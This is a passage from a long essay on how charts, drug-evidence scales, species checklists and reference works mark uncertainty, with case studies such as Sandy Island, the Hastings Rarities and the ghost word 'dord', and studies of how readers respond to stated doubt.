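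These limits are supposed to hold for 95% of charted depths, so they can also give a rough probability. If errors follow a bell curve centred on the charted depth, the chance that this spot is shallower than 8.5 metres is about 12% in zone C and less than one in a million in zone A1. At 12%, even the captain in the narrow channel, who could accept a risk of up to 10% to avoid losing a day, should wait for the tide or go round.

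The calculation covers only errors in the charted depths, but a survey may also have missed a rock altogether. A2 and B allow the same error in depth, but surveyors searched the whole seabed in A2. In B, a rock may lie undetected between the lines the survey ship sailed.

Before electronic charts, mariners judged a paper chart from its source diagram, a small plan that showed when and how surveyors had worked in each area. A grade is quicker to read but leaves out the date. Over shifting sand, a survey that was good enough for A1 may be out of date within a few years, so a navigator still has reason to look up the details, which an electronic chart can store with the grade. Admiralty says navigators do not need to switch to paper in a zone graded C or worse. The paper chart uses the same data, so it is no more accurate.

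### How the scales differ

| Scale | Who assigns the grade | Does "not assessed" differ from "weak"? | Does the grade tell readers what to do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug Efficacy Study | Outside experts, then the FDA | No; an untested drug could count as ineffective | Not on the label, but the final verdict decided whether the drug stayed on sale |
| GRADE | The authors of each review or guideline | Partly; "very low" can mean very little evidence or very bad evidence | No; the advice has its own grade |
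| Task Force letters | An appointed panel of experts | Partly; I is separate from D but includes poor evidence | Yes, except for I |
| British National Formulary symbols | The regulator for the triangle, an editorial committee for "less suitable" | Neither symbol grades the evidence | Yes; report side effects, or consider another drug first |
| Zones of confidence | The hydrographic office that makes the chart | Yes; U is separate from D | No |

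None of these schemes lets a company grade its own product, but hydrographic offices often grade surveys that they or their navies carried out. This is less of a problem because the grades have published limits in metres, so a later survey can show whether the depths in a zone were as accurate as its grade implied. A rating of "probably effective" cannot be checked so simply. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* argues that the FDA has its own political priorities and cannot be relied on to act against drugs it has already approved. It treats the Drug Efficacy Study, which used outside panels, as an instructive precedent.

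A cautious captain should treat zones U and D alike, since an area that nobody has graded may be as bad as the worst. The hydrographic office should treat them differently, because it may be able to grade a U zone from old survey records, while improving a D zone requires a new survey by ship. Drug companies faced a similar difference in cost. A drug that the panels had marked down because its maker submitted too little paperwork might need only a better file, whereas one that nobody had tested needed a new trial.

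Whether a grade should come with advice depends on how much its readers have in common. Doctors deciding whether to screen healthy adults face much the same choice, so one letter grade can serve most of them. Ships differ too much for the same advice to suit most of them. A boat that draws 3 metres could cross the same 10-metre spot in zone C with at least 4.5 metres to spare, unless the survey had missed a rock.

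## Identifying a species only as far as the evidence allows

A grade shows how well supported a statement is without changing it. Naturalists often make the statement less specific instead. A birdwatcher who is too far from a tern to make out its bill can confidently write "common or Arctic tern", whereas "Arctic tern" would be a guess. British birdwatchers do this so often that they call such a bird a "commic" tern.

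Naturalists can limit a claim to what the evidence supports more easily than mapmakers can, because biologists have already sorted similar species into genera and similar genera into families. Anyone who names the right species has also named the right genus and family, so a broader name gives less detail but is at least as likely to be right.

### When a key runs out

An identification key is a series of numbered steps, each with two contrasting descriptions. The reader picks the description that fits the specimen, goes to the step it points to, and continues until a step ends in a name.

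Sometimes a specimen lacks the feature that a step depends on. Botanists separate many plants of the carrot family by their ripe fruits, for example, but the specimen may still be in flower. The reader can then follow both branches and see whether a later step rules one out, perhaps because everything on that branch has yellow flowers and this plant's are white. If neither is ruled out, the reader should stop and name the smallest group that contains all the remaining candidates. A missing feature near the end of the key may leave two species of one genus, while one near the beginning may leave half the family. A careful author therefore gives several features at each step and starts with those that are usually visible.

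A key can also lead to a wrong name without any sign of error. A key to British snails contains only British species, so someone using it to identify a foreign snail that arrived on a pot plant can end up with the name of a British one. In *Open Nomenclature in the biodiversity era*, a review of how zoologists express doubt about identifications, Sigovini, Keppel and Tagliapietra warn that a specimen missing from the keys may belong to a non-native species or one new to science.

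### Signs in species names

Zoologists add a short sign to the name when their identification is incomplete. The table gives the meanings that Sigovini and colleagues describe or recommend.

| Sign | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| sp. | *Nucula* sp. | The genus is *Nucula*, but the species is unidentified for now |
| cf. | *Polycera* cf. *hedgpethi* | Most features match this species, but some are unclear |
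| aff. | *Pourtalesia* aff. *alcocki* | The specimen resembles this species but differs from it, and may be a new one |
| ? | *Tubifex tubifex* ? | The identification followed the proper steps but is still uncertain |
| indet. | *Lekanesphaera* indet. | The specimen is too damaged or incomplete to identify further |
| stet. | Teredinidae stet. | The identifier chose to stop at this level, here a family |

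Unlike a blank on a chart, "sp.", "indet." and "stet." give different reasons for stopping before a full name. Someone who wants a species name has little reason to re-examine an "indet." specimen with missing parts, but a "stet." specimen may need only an hour under a microscope. Sigovini and colleagues proposed "stet." because they knew of no existing sign for stopping by choice. Many zoologists have used "sp." for all three cases, so the reason is often unclear on older lists.

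Like "doubtful" on sea charts, the signs for doubt have no consistent meaning. Some authors use "cf." for a more confident identification than "aff.", some do the reverse, and others treat them as synonyms. The international code for animal names does not settle which use is correct, since the signs are not part of the name. Bengtson (1988), in *Open nomenclature*, advised fossil specialists against using "aff.", "cf." and "?" as three degrees of uncertainty, because readers then interpret them inconsistently. He found that most specialists preferred "aff." for a possible new species related to a known one, and "cf." or "?" for plain uncertainty. This system, like the new definition of "existence doubtful" on sea charts, does not require specialists to agree on how sure they are.

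Some database software treats a question mark as a wildcard that matches any character, so Sigovini and colleagues suggest writing "sp. inc." (uncertain species) instead. Two laboratories may also use the name "*Nucula* sp. 1" for different animals, so the review recommends adding a reference to the author and year, or to a preserved specimen that others can examine.

Botanists use an exclamation mark for the opposite purpose. Placed after a specimen's details, it means that the author has seen that specimen. For instance, "K!" means that the author has seen the specimen in the herbarium, or collection of dried plants, at Kew. Like van Deventer's circle on his map of Gelderland, the mark records something the author did. It separates specimens the author examined from those the author knew only from other people's descriptions, but it doesn't guarantee that the author identified the plant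 correctly.

### Hypothetical birds

A species is either on a regional checklist or not, so the list can't show that a species probably occurs there. The American Ornithologists' Union (AOU), which kept the standard checklist for North America, therefore added an *Appendix* of species that people had reported in the region but whose occurrence the compilers considered hypothetical. The reports might lack a specimen, photograph or recording, or the bird might have escaped from captivity.

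These are different kinds of doubt. If a hundred people have photographed an escaped parrot, there may be no doubt about what it was or where it was seen. Some birds were on the list for a reason unrelated to evidence. In 1983 the AOU stopped counting Greenland as part of its region and moved seven species known only from there to the hypothetical list. It later readmitted Greenland and restored six of them. A reader who saw only the word "hypothetical" could have mistaken a well-documented Greenland bird for a rumour, although the appendix began by stating the possible reasons for listing a species.

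A species can move from the appendix to the main list when the evidence for it improves. The *AOS 64th Supplement to the Checklist of NA Birds* (2023) reports that the committee of the American Ornithological Society, the AOU's successor, added three species to the main list in a year, one of them from the appendix.

Reports of rare birds usually go first to a records committee, a panel that examines the observer's description and photographs and then votes. The vote depends on what the members know as well as on the evidence. *The ABA Checklist Committee in an Evolving World* (Pyle, 2024) describes a bird seen in Chicago in 2012 that observers identified as a small-billed elaenia, a South American flycatcher. The American Birding Association's committee rejected the record after three rounds of voting, then accepted it after South American ornithologists analysed the evidence. If the members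 had doubted only which elaenia it was, "*Elaenia* sp.", meaning an elaenia of unspecified species, would have been correct throughout.

Breeding atlases, which map where birds nest, use three levels of evidence. The exact rules vary, but a bird singing in suitable habitat in the nesting season typically counts as possible breeding. A pair that holds a territory for a week or more counts as probable, and a nest with eggs or an adult carrying food to its young counts as confirmed. The levels depend on what the observer saw the birds do, so a cautious observer and a bold one should choose the same level. But they also depend on effort. A volunteer who visits a wood only once may hear a singing warbler and record "possible", when they would have found the nest on a second visit.

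### The Hastings Rarities

Checklists also have to deal with records that are precise, well preserved and perhaps fraudulent. Between 1892 and 1930, naturalists recorded an extraordinary number of rare birds around Hastings, on the south coast of England. Most of the birds had reportedly been shot or found dead nearby, and many passed through the shop of George Bristow, a local taxidermist. Collectors prized rare birds killed in Britain, so a dealer could profit by passing off a foreign specimen as a local one.

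In August 1962 the journal *British Birds* rejected 595 of these records, 542 of specimens and 53 of sightings. This removed 16 species and 13 subspecies from the British list. The statistician John Nelder set out part of the case in *A statistical examination of the Hastings Rarities*.

Nelder took 1,015 occurrences of rare birds in Sussex and Kent from county bird books and reports, counting a pair or a flock as one occurrence. He left out any record without an observer's name or a year, and any that an author had put in square brackets to show doubt. He divided the rest by area and period and sorted the birds into three classes of rarity. The rarest class was birds with fewer than 20 accepted English examples in the standard handbook. The table shows that class's share of all occurrences.

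| Area | 1895–1924 | 1925–1954 |
|---|---|---|
| Within about 20 miles of Hastings | 243 of 516 (47%) | 54 of 208 (26%) |
| Rest of Sussex | 15 of 76 (20%) | 19 of 64 (30%) |
| Rest of Kent | 11 of 44 (25%) | 26 of 107 (24%) |

The early Hastings records do not match the rest. If the true proportions were the same everywhere, chance would produce a mismatch as large as the one Nelder found less than once in a trillion times. Keener observers would explain a larger total, but not such a large share of the rarest birds. In the rest of Kent, the total more than doubled between the two periods, while the share of the rarest birds hardly changed. Location does not explain the mismatch either, because Hastings had an ordinary share after 1924.

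Pairs and flocks were also too common. Of the occurrences in the rarest class, 25.1% of those at Hastings in the early period involved more than one bird, compared with 12.0% elsewhere. Birds that stray far from their range usually turn up alone, but a dealer buying from a country where the species is common could easily get two.

The figures could not show that any particular bird was a fraud, but Nelder concluded that they warranted a thorough investigation. Two of the journal's editors investigated and found almost no first-hand evidence of how people had found and collected the birds.

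Bristow's defenders have replied that less extreme rarities were too familiar around Hastings to be worth publishing, which would inflate the share of the rarest among published records. This can't be the whole explanation. At the proportions found elsewhere, 243 occurrences of the rarest class would imply about 970 rarities in all. Naturalists would have had to leave some 450 of them unpublished, and the Hastings area would have had about eight times as many rarities as the rest of Sussex and Kent together.

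The defenders have a better argument when they question how the fraud could have worked. Local ornithologists inspected 283 of the specimens when they were freshly dead or newly mounted, and 118 of the records date from the First World War, when importing chilled birds would have been very hard. This is reason to doubt that every record was false and to be careful about blaming Bristow for all of them, but it doesn't explain the pattern Nelder found.

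The editors accepted that they were rejecting genuine records along with false ones. Nelder had estimated that if Hastings had followed the same trend as the rest of Sussex, it would have had about 247 occurrences in the early period instead of 516, though he did not rely much on this figure. The editors later suggested that about 250 of the 595 rejected records might be genuine. If so, they removed about 345 false records and 250 genuine ones. The numbers are rough, partly because Nelder counted a flock once, while the editors listed many birds individually.

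The deletions did little harm to the British list, and most of it was temporary. One well-documented bird is enough to put a species back on the list, and the British Trust for Ornithology (BTO) reports that most of the deleted species have returned because of other records. For someone studying how bird movements have changed, the loss is permanent, because a sighting in 1990 is not evidence that the species reached Sussex in 1905. The editors offered to reinstate any record if someone made a good case for it, and they reinstated a 1912 bluethroat record in the same issue. Seven years later they had made no further progress. Checking hundreds of old records one at a time was thankless work, and it was not clear who should do it.

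Nobody disputed the specimens' species, only where the birds had died. A museum could therefore keep the species name on a specimen's label and mark the locality as doubtful, which is another way of giving a less specific answer. The journal also printed a numbered list of the rejected records, so anyone can still re-examine the Hastings birds, unlike the African kingdoms that d'Anville left off his map.

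### A rule for choosing the level

iNaturalist is a website and app where people post photographs and sound recordings of wild plants and animals and help one another identify them. Its image-recognition software suggests names. When no species stands out, the app may display a message that it is "pretty sure" of the genus or family, with a list of possible species underneath.

Such suggestions can be made by giving each candidate species a probability, adding up the probabilities of the species in each group, and choosing the most specific group whose total reaches a set threshold. If the threshold is above 50%, two genera can never both reach it, because their combined probability cannot exceed 100%.

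Suppose the beetle in a photograph has a 0.50 probability of being species A and a 0.35 probability of being species B, which is in the same genus. The remaining 0.15 is the probability that it is species C, which is in another genus of the same family.

| Answer | Probability | Reaches 80%? | Reaches 95%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species A | 0.50 | No | No |
| The genus of A and B | 0.50 + 0.35 = 0.85 | Yes | No |
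| The family of A, B and C | 0.85 + 0.15 = 1.00 | Yes | Yes |

At a threshold of 80%, the answer is the genus, and at 95% it is the family. Someone counting beetles for a school project may be happy with the genus. A customs officer looking for a pest may need the species, and in that case should send the beetle to a specialist.

The certainty about the family depends on the assumption that A, B and C are the only candidates. Software that was not trained on the true species can divide all the probability among the wrong species, much as the snail key leads to a British name.

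The rule can also discard useful information, because it allows only groups that biologists have named. If the probabilities were 50% for A, 5% for B and 45% for C, the genus of A and B would reach only 55%. With an 80% threshold, the rule would then give the family, which might contain thousands of species. "Either A or C" would be right 95% of the time and far more informative. Some birdwatchers already give answers of this kind, such as "common or Arctic tern".

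People on iNaturalist also decide by agreement how precisely to name an organism. An observation needs a date, a place, and a photograph or recording of a wild organism. It becomes "research grade" when at least two people agree on the species and they make up more than two-thirds of those who have identified it. If two people choose species A and one chooses species B in the same genus, only two-thirds agree, so the shared identification stays at the genus. One more vote for A makes it three out of four, and the observation qualifies. Users can also vote that the evidence will not support a more precise name, and an observation can then become research grade at genus level.

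If one person accepts the software's suggested species name and a second simply agrees, the two matching names are weaker evidence than they look, as with charts copied from one another.

### Mushrooms

Many mushroom guides list whether each species is safe to eat, and they mark some as "edibility unknown". Readers should treat this label the same way as "poisonous". Guides should still keep the two labels separate, because a doctor treating someone who has eaten the mushroom needs to know whether it has a record of poisoning people or no record at all.

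"Edible" usually means that many people have eaten a species without apparent harm, so the label is less certain than it sounds. Europeans had long eaten *Tricholoma equestre*, a yellow mushroom known as man on horseback. In 2001 French doctors reported that 12 people had suffered severe muscle damage after eating it at several meals in a row, and that three of them had died.

A less specific identification can be enough to reject a mushroom but not enough to eat it. The genus *Amanita* includes the death cap, which destroys the liver, and Caesar's mushroom, which many people consider a delicacy. Someone who can identify a mushroom only as "*Amanita* sp." should therefore leave it alone. The rule for choosing a level doesn't protect a reader who checks only whether the answer passed the threshold. Suppose A, B and C are mushroom species and only B is deadly. The genus passes at 80%, but there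 is a 35% chance that the mushroom is B. To decide whether to eat it, the reader should add up the probabilities of all the poisonous candidates, whatever their genus, and throw the mushroom away unless the total is practically zero.

Identification apps have done poorly on this task. In a test published in 2023, Australian poisons specialists and botanists gave three apps photographs of 78 mushrooms. The best app named 49% correctly, and the other two, including iNaturalist, each named 35%. The apps recognised between 27% and 67% of the death caps. Image recognition has improved since then, so current apps may well score higher. But the share of correct names doesn't fully measure safety. If an app identifies a death cap only as "*Amanita*, do not eat", its user is as protected as if it had given the full name, but a user who is given the name of an edible lookalike could die from eating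 the mushroom.

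## How errors outlived the warnings attached to them

A doubt mark helps later readers only if everyone who copies the entry also copies the mark. Copyists sometimes dropped or garbled the marks, as with Tao Hongjing's red ink and Smith's line of crosses. Parker (2018) notes in *Pepys Island as a Pacific stepping stone* that they could rarely avoid copying, because printing was expensive and few sources were available. Copying a false statement can also make it seem better supported, because each copy can look like a separate source.

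### Sandy Island

In 1876 the master of the whaling ship *Velocity* reported heavy breakers near the Chesterfield and Bampton reefs in the Coral Sea, between Australia and New Caledonia. The master also reported "a line of sandy islets" farther east, running north and south for 13 minutes of latitude, or about 24 kilometres. The British Admiralty included the report in its 1879 sailing directions, which The Border Mail quotes in *Origins of undiscovered island discovered*.

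By 1908 the islets had become a single island on an Admiralty chart, drawn as a long shape with a dotted outline, named Sandy Island and credited to the *Velocity*. *The mystery of an island that isn't there* (Meylan, 2012) reproduces the chart's printed caution that its details came from many navigators over many years, so the positions of dangers might not be exact. This warning was weak because it applied to every island on the chart and concerned where they were, not whether they existed.

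Later sailors failed to find Sandy Island, and chartmakers marked it ED ("existence doubtful"), according to *Obituary: Sandy Island (1876–2012)* (Seton, Williams and colleagues, 2013). Australian surveyors found at least 1,488 metres of water in the area. Seton and colleagues write that France removed the island from its charts in 1974 and Australia in 1985. But GIM International's *Sandy Island Mystery Solved 33 Years Ago* reports that the French hydrographic service sent naval aircraft over the spot in 1979 and deleted the island that March. Both dates could be right if the service corrected one chart in 1974 and its other publications in 1979.

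Up to this point the doubt mark had worked, though it took about a century, but the island survived in a computer file. An American military mapping agency had converted paper charts into the World Vector Shoreline, a digital record of the world's coasts that included Sandy Island. Seton and colleagues don't identify the chart the agency used. If it had a dotted outline or the letters ED, neither reached the file's users, who saw an ordinary coast. Scientists adopted the file widely because it was free and worked with common software. Some built a second coastline database from it, which came with a popular mapping program.

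In October 2012 scientists aboard the Australian research ship *Southern Surveyor* noticed that Google Earth and their own data showed an island 25 kilometres long and 5 wide, while the captain's charts showed only water. The ship passed 5 kilometres south of the supposed island, and the crew saw open sea. The water along the ship's track was never shallower than about 1,300 metres. In 2000 a group of radio amateurs had already found no island there, according to The Register's *Sandy Island does exist* (2012).

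### The false confirmation

When newspapers reported the missing island that November, some scientists argued online that it must be real because it appeared in several global datasets. Two sets of seafloor data gave its height as 1 metre above sea level, and a third gave 2 metres. Satellite maps of sea temperature had a gap at the same place, as they do over land.

Seton and colleagues explain how one mistake produced all this agreement:

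1. The World Vector Shoreline contained the outline of Sandy Island, and it became the standard coastline for scientific work.
2. Scientists who prepared other datasets used that coastline as a land mask, which labels each spot as land or water so that software can process the two differently.
3. The mask labelled Sandy Island as land. The depth data therefore showed a height above sea level there, and the temperature maps showed nothing.
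4. People who compared the finished datasets found the same island in each and took this for independent confirmation.

Google Earth went wrong in a similar way. It displays satellite photographs inside coastlines and the seafloor outside them. It had no photograph of land at Sandy Island, so it displayed a black shape.

A dataset supports the island's existence only if it would have looked different without the island. The mask would have created the gap in the temperature maps either way, so the gap was not evidence of an island. Unmasked satellite photographs showed water. Satellites also found no sign of the extra plant life detected around nearby reefs.

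Nobody knows what the whalers saw. Seton and colleagues suggest that it may have been a raft of pumice, a floating volcanic rock. After an eruption near Tonga in 2001–02, such rafts drifted within 20 kilometres of the spot. GIM International also mentions a mistake in longitude as a possible explanation, since the real Bampton reefs lie just to the west. The *Velocity*'s islets were reported at 159°57′ east. If someone wrote 159 for 158, they were really at 158°57′, and The Hongkong Government Gazette's *Notice to Mariners* of 1877 put the eastern edge of Bampton Reef at nearly 159°. This is only a guess, but a one-digit error in an otherwise accurate report could explain the phantom island.

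### The Mountains of Kong

Few ships crossed the part of the sea where Sandy Island was charted, but the Mountains of Kong, an imaginary West African range, lasted for most of a century even though European explorers were travelling in the region. Bassett and Porter (1991), in *‘From the Best Authorities’*, trace the range to two maps that James Rennell made in 1798 for the explorer Mungo Park's book of travels. Park had seen distant mountains, which Bassett and Porter think may have been isolated hills a little over 200 metres high. Rennell believed that the Niger flowed east and ended inland, and a long range to the south would explain why it never reached the sea.

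D'Anville's 1729 map of the Guinea coast had marked part of this region as unknown, with a note north of the Asante kingdom that read "We have no knowledge whatsoever of what is beyond these lands". Rennell replaced this admission of ignorance with a conjecture, which other mapmakers copied. In 1815 the editors of Park's last journal wrote of the mountains that "there appears to be no doubt", although a reviewer disputed this the same year.

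Bassett and Porter found forty maps from 1798 to 1892 that show and name the range. An American map of 1848 shows it as 3,950 kilometres long, and a German map of 1850 shows it as 525. On average, maps made after 1850 place it about 115 kilometres farther south than earlier maps do. The mapmakers agreed that the mountains existed but not on where they began or ended, as one would expect if they had copied the name without having any measurements.

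The explorers René Caillié, Hugh Clapperton and the Lander brothers went to West Africa but helped to keep the nonexistent range on maps, according to Princeton University Library's *Evolution of the Map of Central, East & West Africa*. They believed they were confirming what others had seen. Unlike in the case of the satellite data, they looked at the land for themselves. But a traveller who expects a great range can easily take a few hills for part of it, so their interpretation still depended on earlier accounts.

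The French officer Louis-Gustave Binger travelled through the region in 1887–89 and reported that the range did not exist. When he described his findings in 1889, he mentioned the maps that showed the range. He left the maps out of the same passage in his 1892 book, and Bassett and Porter infer that he no longer needed to argue against them.

### A false word and a false nickname

Dictionary editors use the term "ghost word" for a word that exists only because of a mistake. The philologist Walter Skeat coined the term in 1886, according to The Phrase Finder's *"Dord" and other ghost words*. The best-known example is "dord", which *Webster's New International Dictionary* defined in 1934 as a term for density in physics and chemistry.

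Merriam-Webster's *Ghost Words* traces "dord" to a slip of paper that a chemistry consultant sent in 1931. The slip read "D or d", meaning that either letter could stand for density. Snopes explains that the dictionary's first edition had mixed abbreviations with ordinary words, but the second was to list abbreviations in a separate section. This slip ended up among the words, and someone read the spaced letters as "dord".

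In February 1939 an editor noticed that the entry had no etymology. He searched the company's files and found no evidence that anyone had ever used the word, and the publisher removed the entry the next year. He could spot the mistake because nearly every other entry had an etymology. A blank in a field that compilers normally fill can mark doubt even if nobody meant it to.

The next error had a similar gap, a missing source, which newspapers later filled. In July 2008 Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old student in New York, added to Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, that the animal was also known as "a Brazilian aardvark". He had made the name up as a joke, as he told Eric Randall in *The New Yorker* (2014), and assumed that someone would notice the missing citation. About a year later he found the name on hundreds of websites.

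Wikiwand's *Brazilian aardvark*, a copy of Wikipedia's article on the case, lists later uses of the nickname in *The Independent*, the *Daily Mail* and two other British newspapers, and in books published by two universities. Wikipedia's article on the coati then cited a newspaper as the source for the nickname, which made the citation circular. Anyone who followed the link would have found a real newspaper using the name, so an editor checking for "failed verification" would have found nothing wrong.

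The dates showed that the nickname was invented, because nobody had used it online before July 2008. Someone checking a suspicious claim should therefore look for the earliest source as well as the most respected one. Copying could never make the island exist, but it could eventually make the nickname true, if enough people came to call a coati a Brazilian aardvark.

### Ten copies of one report

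Ten copies of a report provide no more evidence than the original, as with the copied charts of the Ostrey reef. Suppose a chartmaker thinks an island has a 10% chance of existing, or odds of 1 to 9. A captain then reports it, and captains are three times as likely to report an island that is there as one that is not. The report triples the odds to 3 to 9, or a 25% chance. Ten independent reports would triple the odds ten times, to about 6,600 to 1. If nine of the ten reports are copies of the first, the odds stay at 3 to 9, because the copyists would have written the same thing whether or not the island existed.

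A copyist adds evidence only by checking something. A chartmaker who found that the captain's report matched the ship's log could raise the odds a little, because a copying error would be less likely, but the captain might still have seen a raft of pumice.

Readers can sometimes detect copying from shared peculiarities. Sandy Island had much the same shape, size and position in modern datasets as on the 1908 chart, which suggests that it was copied rather than surveyed again. A shared name is weaker evidence. Some older maps also have a Sandy Island, but Seton and colleagues concluded that it was a different one because it was much smaller and in another place.

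### Errata, new editions and notices to mariners

A correction has to reach the people who already have the error. An errata list, a page of corrections added to a book, helps only readers who check it before using a faulty entry. Someone who copies the entry will probably not copy the correction from another page. A new edition puts the correction where readers will see it, but the old copies remain unchanged. Anyone who opens a 1934 printing of *Webster's* can still find the erroneous entry "dord" on page 771.

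Notices to mariners deal with this better, because navigators use them to correct the charts they already own. The Admiralty began issuing them in 1834, according to Antique Print Map Room's *Central Pacific Ocean Islands between 160 East & 150 West Longitude*. A notice of July 1876 in The Gazette, the British government's official journal, gives the position of a reported reef in the Coral Sea. It states that the Admiralty accepted the position because the ship had taken its bearings from a known islet the day before. The notice ends with the numbers of the affected charts and the pages to correct in the sailing directions.

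The last part is especially useful because it identifies the copies that contain the error. The Admiralty could make such a list because it had published all the copies. The French service had no list of the databases and websites that had copied Sandy Island. Once scientists traced the error to the shared coastline in 2012, they could correct it there and in the datasets that depended on it.

A correction can also rest on weak evidence. The Queensland notice that described Bampton Reef relied mainly on one whaling captain's report to the authorities. It added several dangers and declared that two charted shoals and an island did not exist. Deleting one of the shoals was fairly safe, since a naval ship had also searched for it without finding it. For the other, the notice gives no evidence beyond the captain's word. It says the island was probably a real one that someone had charted in east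 longitude instead of west. This is better than a bare deletion because it accounts for the original report.

### The 123 islands

By the nineteenth century, mistaken islands had been accumulating on Pacific charts for hundreds of years. James Burney, a British naval captain, looked for the reports behind them, and his *Chronological History of the Voyages and Discoveries in the South Sea* (1817) included a chapter on islands on the charts "concerning which no other notices are found". Like Ortelius's lists of unplaced towns, the chapter kept the names available to later readers.

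The Admiralty went further in 1875 and removed 123 islands from its Pacific chart. Frederick Evans, its chief hydrographer, decided which ones to delete. *The World As It Never Was* (Brooke-Hitching, 2016) reports that they had been marked ED. Naval officers had searched for such islands, an effort that Boating NZ's *Existence doubtful* (2020) describes as costly and risky.

According to *The Man Who Erased Islands From Our Maps* (Moore, 2015), three of the 123 removed islands were real. That is 2.4%, above the 1% threshold for the Ostrey reef. But a lookout can see most islands by day, so leaving one off the chart is less dangerous than leaving off a reef. A false island, like a false spring, can also kill a crew that is short of water. The removal was probably right on balance, though it left crews at risk of running into one of the three real islands at night.

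Evans also missed some. Moore reports that Morrell Island, supposedly north-west of Hawaii, stayed on various maps until the 1920s and was still on Lufthansa's globes in the 1980s. Los Buenos Jardines, a pair of islands first described in 1529, lasted until the 1970s, although people had questioned them all along.

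## How readers respond to admitted doubt and to citations

We have no measurements of how readers responded to most early reference works, only sales, copying and the occasional comment, which are hard to interpret. Nobody asked the captains who sailed the Pacific, for example, how far they believed in the doubtful islands on their charts. Printers reissued Hondius's copy of Smith's map of Virginia many times, so people must have bought it, but they may not have believed in the rivers beyond the crosses. D'Anville's reputation survived the blanks on his map of Africa, but buyers may have wanted the map for its coasts.

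Researchers have since surveyed mariners and run experiments on readers of encyclopedias, news reports and AI answers. Their results can seem to conflict because different researchers use "trust" to mean different things.

### Trust, belief and correct reliance

Suppose a captain short of water sees a spring marked "reported" on a chart of Ostrey. His trust in the source is his opinion of the chartmaker, which affects whether he buys the next edition. His belief in the statement is how likely he thinks it is that the spring exists. Correct reliance means steering for the spring if it exists and getting water elsewhere if it does not.

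A warning can make readers more doubtful without helping them decide which answers to rely on. Suppose an AI system gives ten answers, seven of them right. A user who accepts them all judges seven correctly. If a warning makes the user reject three at random, about two of those will be right and one wrong, and the user will judge only 5.8 correctly on average. If the warning appears on only the three wrong answers and the user rejects those, the user will judge all ten correctly.

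### Mariners and the zones of confidence

In 2011 an IHO working group surveyed mariners on how well they understood the signs of data quality on their charts. IHO's *Summary Report on a Survey by the Data Quality Working Group* (2012) analyses 574 of the more than 600 replies, from both professional and leisure sailors, at least two-thirds of whom had over ten years' experience. Hydrographic offices passed on the questionnaire and people chose whether to answer, so sailors who care about charts may be overrepresented.

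Of the 193 users of electronic charts, 149 (77%) did not use the zones of confidence, which those charts show as patterns of stars. Of the 109 users of paper charts who said their charts had a small diagram of the zones, 82 (75%) did use the zones. The IHO concluded that mariners disliked the electronic display. That may be right, but the comparison favours paper, because the 109 would not include anyone who had never noticed the diagram.

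Sailors who ignored the diagrams on paper charts most often explained that they had travelled the same route many times. Among those who gave a reason in their own words, the most common was "I trust that the charts are correct". These sailors trusted the charts so much that they did not look at the diagrams describing the charts' limits.

The questionnaire also asked sailors whether they understood various marks and notes, and those who said yes had to explain them.

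| Mark or note | Said they understood | Of those, explained it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| "Unsurveyed" | 88% | 94% |
| PA (position approximate) | 62% | 98% |
| PD (position doubtful) | 62% | 90% |
| ED (existence doubtful) | 62% | 82% |
| SD (sounding doubtful) | 62% | 79% |
| Rep'd (1999) | 62% | 36% |
| Depth in upright figures, a sign that it is less reliable | 44% | 36% |

The five abbreviations share the 62% figure because the questionnaire mistakenly asked about them all at once. The figures suggest that only about 22% of those asked could explain "Rep'd" to the marker's standard, which required saying that the report was unconfirmed. A captain who leaves that out may still steer clear of the rock. The 82% for ED is also less reliable than it looks, because the IHO's own definitions of ED and Rep overlapped at the time.

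Of these seven, the plain word "Unsurveyed" did best. The upright figures did worst, and many sailors thought they meant a change between feet and metres. Readers can at least tell that an ordinary word has a meaning to look up, but they can easily overlook a change of typeface or explain it away.

The working group decided to drop the single grade from S-101, the planned new standard for electronic charts. Hydro International's *Safe Navigation with Uncertain Hydrographic Data* explains why and describes the planned replacement. A main complaint was that the grade took no account of time. On the Goodwin Sands, off the English coast, a bank had moved 1,500 metres between two surveys, and sand lay above the water at low tide where the depth had been 20 metres twelve years earlier. The chart still had the top grade, which implies that positions are right to within about 5 metres, because the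 latest survey had been good when it was done.

Under the plan, each chart would store the parts of the grade separately, such as the error in depth, the coverage of the survey and how fast the seabed changes. The ship's system would then combine them, perhaps with the tide and the depth of the keel, into one overlay that the navigator could switch on. The captain with the 8.5-metre keel would no longer have to do this calculation himself, as he does with the stars. Most respondents had favoured a coloured overlay, but people can like a display without navigating any better with it, so the group also arranged for a university to test designs on practising mariners. Admiralty was still explaining the stars to navigators in 2023.

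### Notices and histories on Wikipedia

Wikipedia keeps every earlier version of an article, but most readers never open the history. Kittur, Suh and Chi (2008), in *Can You Ever Trust a Wiki?*, showed readers some of this information in a chart of how stable an article was and how its editors had behaved. The chart changed how much people trusted the article, on several types of page.

Wikipedia's own notices, such as the banner saying that an article's neutrality is disputed, only report problems. Kuznetsov and colleagues (2022), in *Templates and Trust-o-Meters*, tested which signals like these affected readers and whether readers noticed them. They showed that a small indicator could raise trust in an article as well as lower it.

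Both studies measured trust, which would also change if a chart made a sound article look shaky. The results therefore show that readers respond to such displays, but not that the displays help them spot false statements. A dispute banner also covers a whole article, so someone looking up a poet's birthplace can't tell from it whether the editors were arguing about the birthplace or the poems.

### Numbers and words for doubt

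Officials who publish statistics often worry that admitting uncertainty will make the public trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments that tested this on 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Some participants read a figure, such as the number of unemployed people, with no mention of uncertainty. Others read the same figure with either a numerical range or a phrase saying it was uncertain.

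Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and in its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the doubt was expressed in words rather than as a range. This is probably because a range limits the doubt. If a report gives unemployment as 1.4 to 1.5 million, the reader knows the error is probably small, whereas "There is some uncertainty around this figure" could mean the true number is twice as high.

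The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives the probability words in its reports fixed meanings. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "very likely" means at least 90%. Budescu and colleagues (2014) asked people in 24 countries what probabilities they thought sentences with these words conveyed. Their answers were closer to 50% than the panel intended. A reader who takes "very likely" to mean 70% thinks the statement has a 30% chance of being wrong, when the panel means at most 10%.

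The panel publishes a key to its terms, but someone who reads a single sentence in a newspaper does not have it. People's interpretations of the terms were closer to the panel's when the sentence gave the numbers beside the words. A sentence usually has room for a figure such as "(over 90%)", whereas a chart could not print a definition beside every ED.

### What users of AI systems do next

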